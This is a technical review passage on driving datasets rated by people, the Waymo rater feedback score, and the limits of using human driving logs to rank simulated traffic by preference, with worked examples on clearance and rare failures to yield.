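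*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset, which includes ratings from trained raters. The dataset contains 4,021 segments of rare situations, such as a pedestrian behaving unexpectedly or animals on the road. A forecasting model generates up to 64 paths for the self-driving car, a program narrows them down, usually to fewer than 12, and a rater selects three. Each selected path starts with ten points. The rater deducts two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving, with further deductions for combined faults.

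The raters scored the model's proposals, not the logged path. Xu and colleagues therefore can't report directly whether raters favoured the log, but the dataset's rater feedback score offers an indirect answer. It gives a new path the points of a nearby rated path, or fewer if the new path lies too far from it. For a rated path with $s$ points, the score at a given time is

$$
\text{score}=\begin{cases} s & \text{if } e\le 1\\ s\times 10^{\,1-e} & \text{if } e>1 \end{cases}
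$$

Here $e$ is the larger of two ratios, one measured along the direction of travel and one across it. Each divides the gap between the two paths by the gap allowed without a penalty. The program takes the best result from the three rated paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and raises any score below 4 to 4.

*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the logged paths score 8.13 on the validation set. The logged path is therefore usually close to one that raters approved of, but we can't tell from this score how often it was close to their favourite. The highest-rated path in a scene can have as few as six points, and the paper doesn't give the average for those paths.

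The score is also too coarse to show whether raters would accept a close pass. For a car travelling at 11 metres per second or more, the sideways allowance at three seconds is one metre. Suppose a rater gives ten points to a path that passes a cyclist at a distance of 1.5 metres at that moment. A path that passes at 0.6 metres would get the same ten points, although the rater might have deducted two for safety.

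Rowe and colleagues also used a small number of ratings to improve a model trained by imitation. Imitation alone brought the model's score to 8.12 on the validation set, almost the same as the log's, so copying the log more closely could hardly raise it further. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 479 rated moments, using the rater feedback score as the reward. On the separate test set, its score rose from 7.91 to 7.99. The gain is small, but it took far less human work than the 633-day estimate might suggest.

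Xu and colleagues find only a mild relationship between this score and average displacement error across 19 entries. According to Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* page, the leaderboard measures the error from the highest-rated path, not from the log. The finding therefore shows that distance in metres can be a poor guide to human ratings even when the target is a path that a rater chose, but not that closeness to the log is a poor guide.

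### From "people drove this way" to "people prefer this"

Using a log to rank rollouts by human preference involves four assumptions:

1. The way people drove reflects what they wanted.
2. What drivers wanted is also what other people would want.
3. One recorded future is a fair standard for every rollout of its scene.
4. Of two rollouts, people prefer the one whose features are nearer the log's.

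Which assumptions the argument requires depends on what "preferred" means. If it means realistic, as in the question Tian and Goel asked their five participants, the argument doesn't require the assumptions about what people wanted, because a log shows real driving even if the driver regretted it. If "preferred" means considerate or safe, all four assumptions have to hold.

Drivers get distracted, misjudge gaps and pass people too closely, so they don't always drive the way they want to. Work on inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that these mistakes are random and average out over many recordings. That assumption works for a driver who occasionally drifts towards the kerb, but not for a habit shared by most drivers. If drivers on a narrow road regularly pass cyclists at 0.6 metres, more logs only add evidence that they prefer 0.6 metres. In such a scene, DPA-OMF would rank a rollout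 that copies the log above an otherwise identical one that leaves 1.5 metres.

Some logs don't record a human decision. Xu and colleagues note that their dataset mixes manual and autonomous driving, so the recording car's path may come from earlier driving software.

A driver's choice also doesn't reveal what a pedestrian wants. If a car passes one metre from someone on foot, the log shows that the driver accepted this gap, perhaps to save time. The pedestrian may have disliked the gap but had no way to change it. The log also records the pedestrian's movements, but these are responses to the car, so waiting at the kerb while ten cars pass doesn't show that the pedestrian prefers to wait.

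Drivers generally obey traffic laws and don't want to hurt anyone, so pedestrians' interests influence the logs to some extent, but only as much as drivers allow. The studies of human judgement also didn't ask anyone to judge a scene from the position of a pedestrian or cyclist in it. Cao and colleagues looked for people with driving experience, Tian and Goel asked participants to compare the scenes with their own driving, and the annotator for DriveCritic was a researcher in autonomous driving.

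Drivers also differ from one another. *Drive My Way* (2026) recorded thirty drivers to study how individuals act in similar situations. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) looks for preferences in takeovers, when a person takes control from the driving software. The takeovers fall into six classes, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative". Unlike an ordinary log, a takeover shows that someone rejected the software's driving. But it reflects the wishes of the person behind the wheel, who might take over because the car was waiting too long for a pedestrian.

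Relying on a single recording is a weakness under any meaning of "preferred", because a driver who waited could just as reasonably have gone first. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) found that 61.3% of scenes in a large collection had at least one path that scored higher than the human driver's. The scores come from rules about safety, progress and comfort, not from people, so people would not necessarily prefer the higher-scoring paths. Among 45,413 human paths that scored below 95 out of 100, all but 160 lost weighted points only for making too little progress. The pairs in DriveCritic that differed only in progress suggest that a person would often prefer the slower human driver's path.

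DPA-OMF compares features instead of positions. This helps when a rollout differs from the log only in which turn it takes, but not when the recorded driver stopped and the simulated one safely went ahead. Cao and colleagues avoided this problem whenever people chose one of the five rollouts, because the ranking then didn't use the log.

The last assumption, that the rollout nearer to the log is better, doesn't follow from people preferring the log itself. The annotator for DriveCritic compared human paths with alternatives, whereas DPA-OMF compares two simulated rollouts that both differ from the log. Suppose a logged car passes a pedestrian at 2 metres, rollout A passes at 1 metre and rollout B at 3.5 metres, and everything else is equal. Clearance has a weight of 2, so at the closest point the weighted difference from the log is 2 for A and 3 for B. DPA-OMF therefore ranks A higher, but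 the pedestrian would almost certainly prefer B.

The preference distance penalises too much clearance and too little equally. A developer could instead penalise clearance only when it falls below the logged value. This would rank considerate driving higher, but it could also produce simulated drivers that keep much farther away than real people do.

### Realism against courtesy

Timid traffic is a problem when the simulation is meant to find faults in driving software. Suppose real drivers fail to yield once in every 1,000 encounters at some type of junction, and the car under test crashes in a tenth of those cases. It would crash once in 10,000 encounters. If preference training makes the simulated drivers fail to yield only once in 10,000 encounters, the test will show one crash in 100,000, and the software will look ten times safer than it is.

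For this reason, Montali and colleagues want simulated traffic to include distracted drivers and close calls. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) chooses the Waymo realism score over measures that mainly check safety rules, because the score compares behaviour with the range of human driving. A high score still doesn't guarantee that rare hazards occur at the right rate.

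Asking people to compare pairs doesn't solve this problem. If one rollout shows a driver yielding and the other shows one barging through, most people will probably call the first more realistic, since yielding is more common. They would be right about each pair, but training on their answers would keep making the rarer behaviour less likely. A single pair can't show how often simulated drivers should barge through, such as once in every 1,000 encounters.

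Ranking by the log has a similar effect, even when the reference model is already perfect. Suppose that people fail to yield in 1% of encounters, that nothing earlier in the scene reveals which drivers will do so, and that the model reproduces this 1% exactly. When a pair contains one rollout of each kind, the one that matches the log wins, so yielding wins 99% of the time. With $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ equal to 1, the preference loss is lowest when

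$$
\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{yield})}{\pi_\theta(\text{fail})}
=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{yield})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{fail})}\times\frac{0.99}{0.01}
=99\times 99=9{,}801
$$

Failures to yield would fall from 1% to about 0.01%, and lower still with a smaller $\alpha$. Actual training may stop well before this, but the calculation shows that the loss raises common behaviour above its true frequency. Self-play fine-tuning differs because it uses the log as the winner, and its ideal end point is the human distribution.

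Too many faults are still a more immediate problem for current simulators than too few. SMART's agents collide more than five times as often as the recorded road users, and even after TrafficRLHF, about one in twenty of CTG's agents collided or left the road within ten seconds. Removing crashes that real drivers wouldn't have, such as driving through a row of parked vehicles, makes a test of ordinary traffic more accurate. The test may still need drivers who misjudge a gap.

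People could help separate these cases if researchers asked them whether a person might plausibly have driven the way a rollout shows, instead of which of two rollouts is better. TrafficRLHF's option to reject all five rollouts comes close to this question. Researchers would still have to estimate how often each plausible fault occurs from recordings, and for rare faults they would need far more driving than the roughly 574 hours in the Waymo dataset.

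A developer can also add hazards deliberately. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tests planners against several kinds of traffic, including agents conditioned to drive in a particular style, such as a cautious one. It argues that surrounding traffic doesn't have to behave perfectly, because a robust planner should cope with unexpected or imperfect behaviour. The conditioned agents don't always drive in the intended style, so the developer has to check what they did in each test. Such tests can show how the software handles an aggressive driver, but to estimate its crash rate on the road, the developer also needs to know how often it would meet one.
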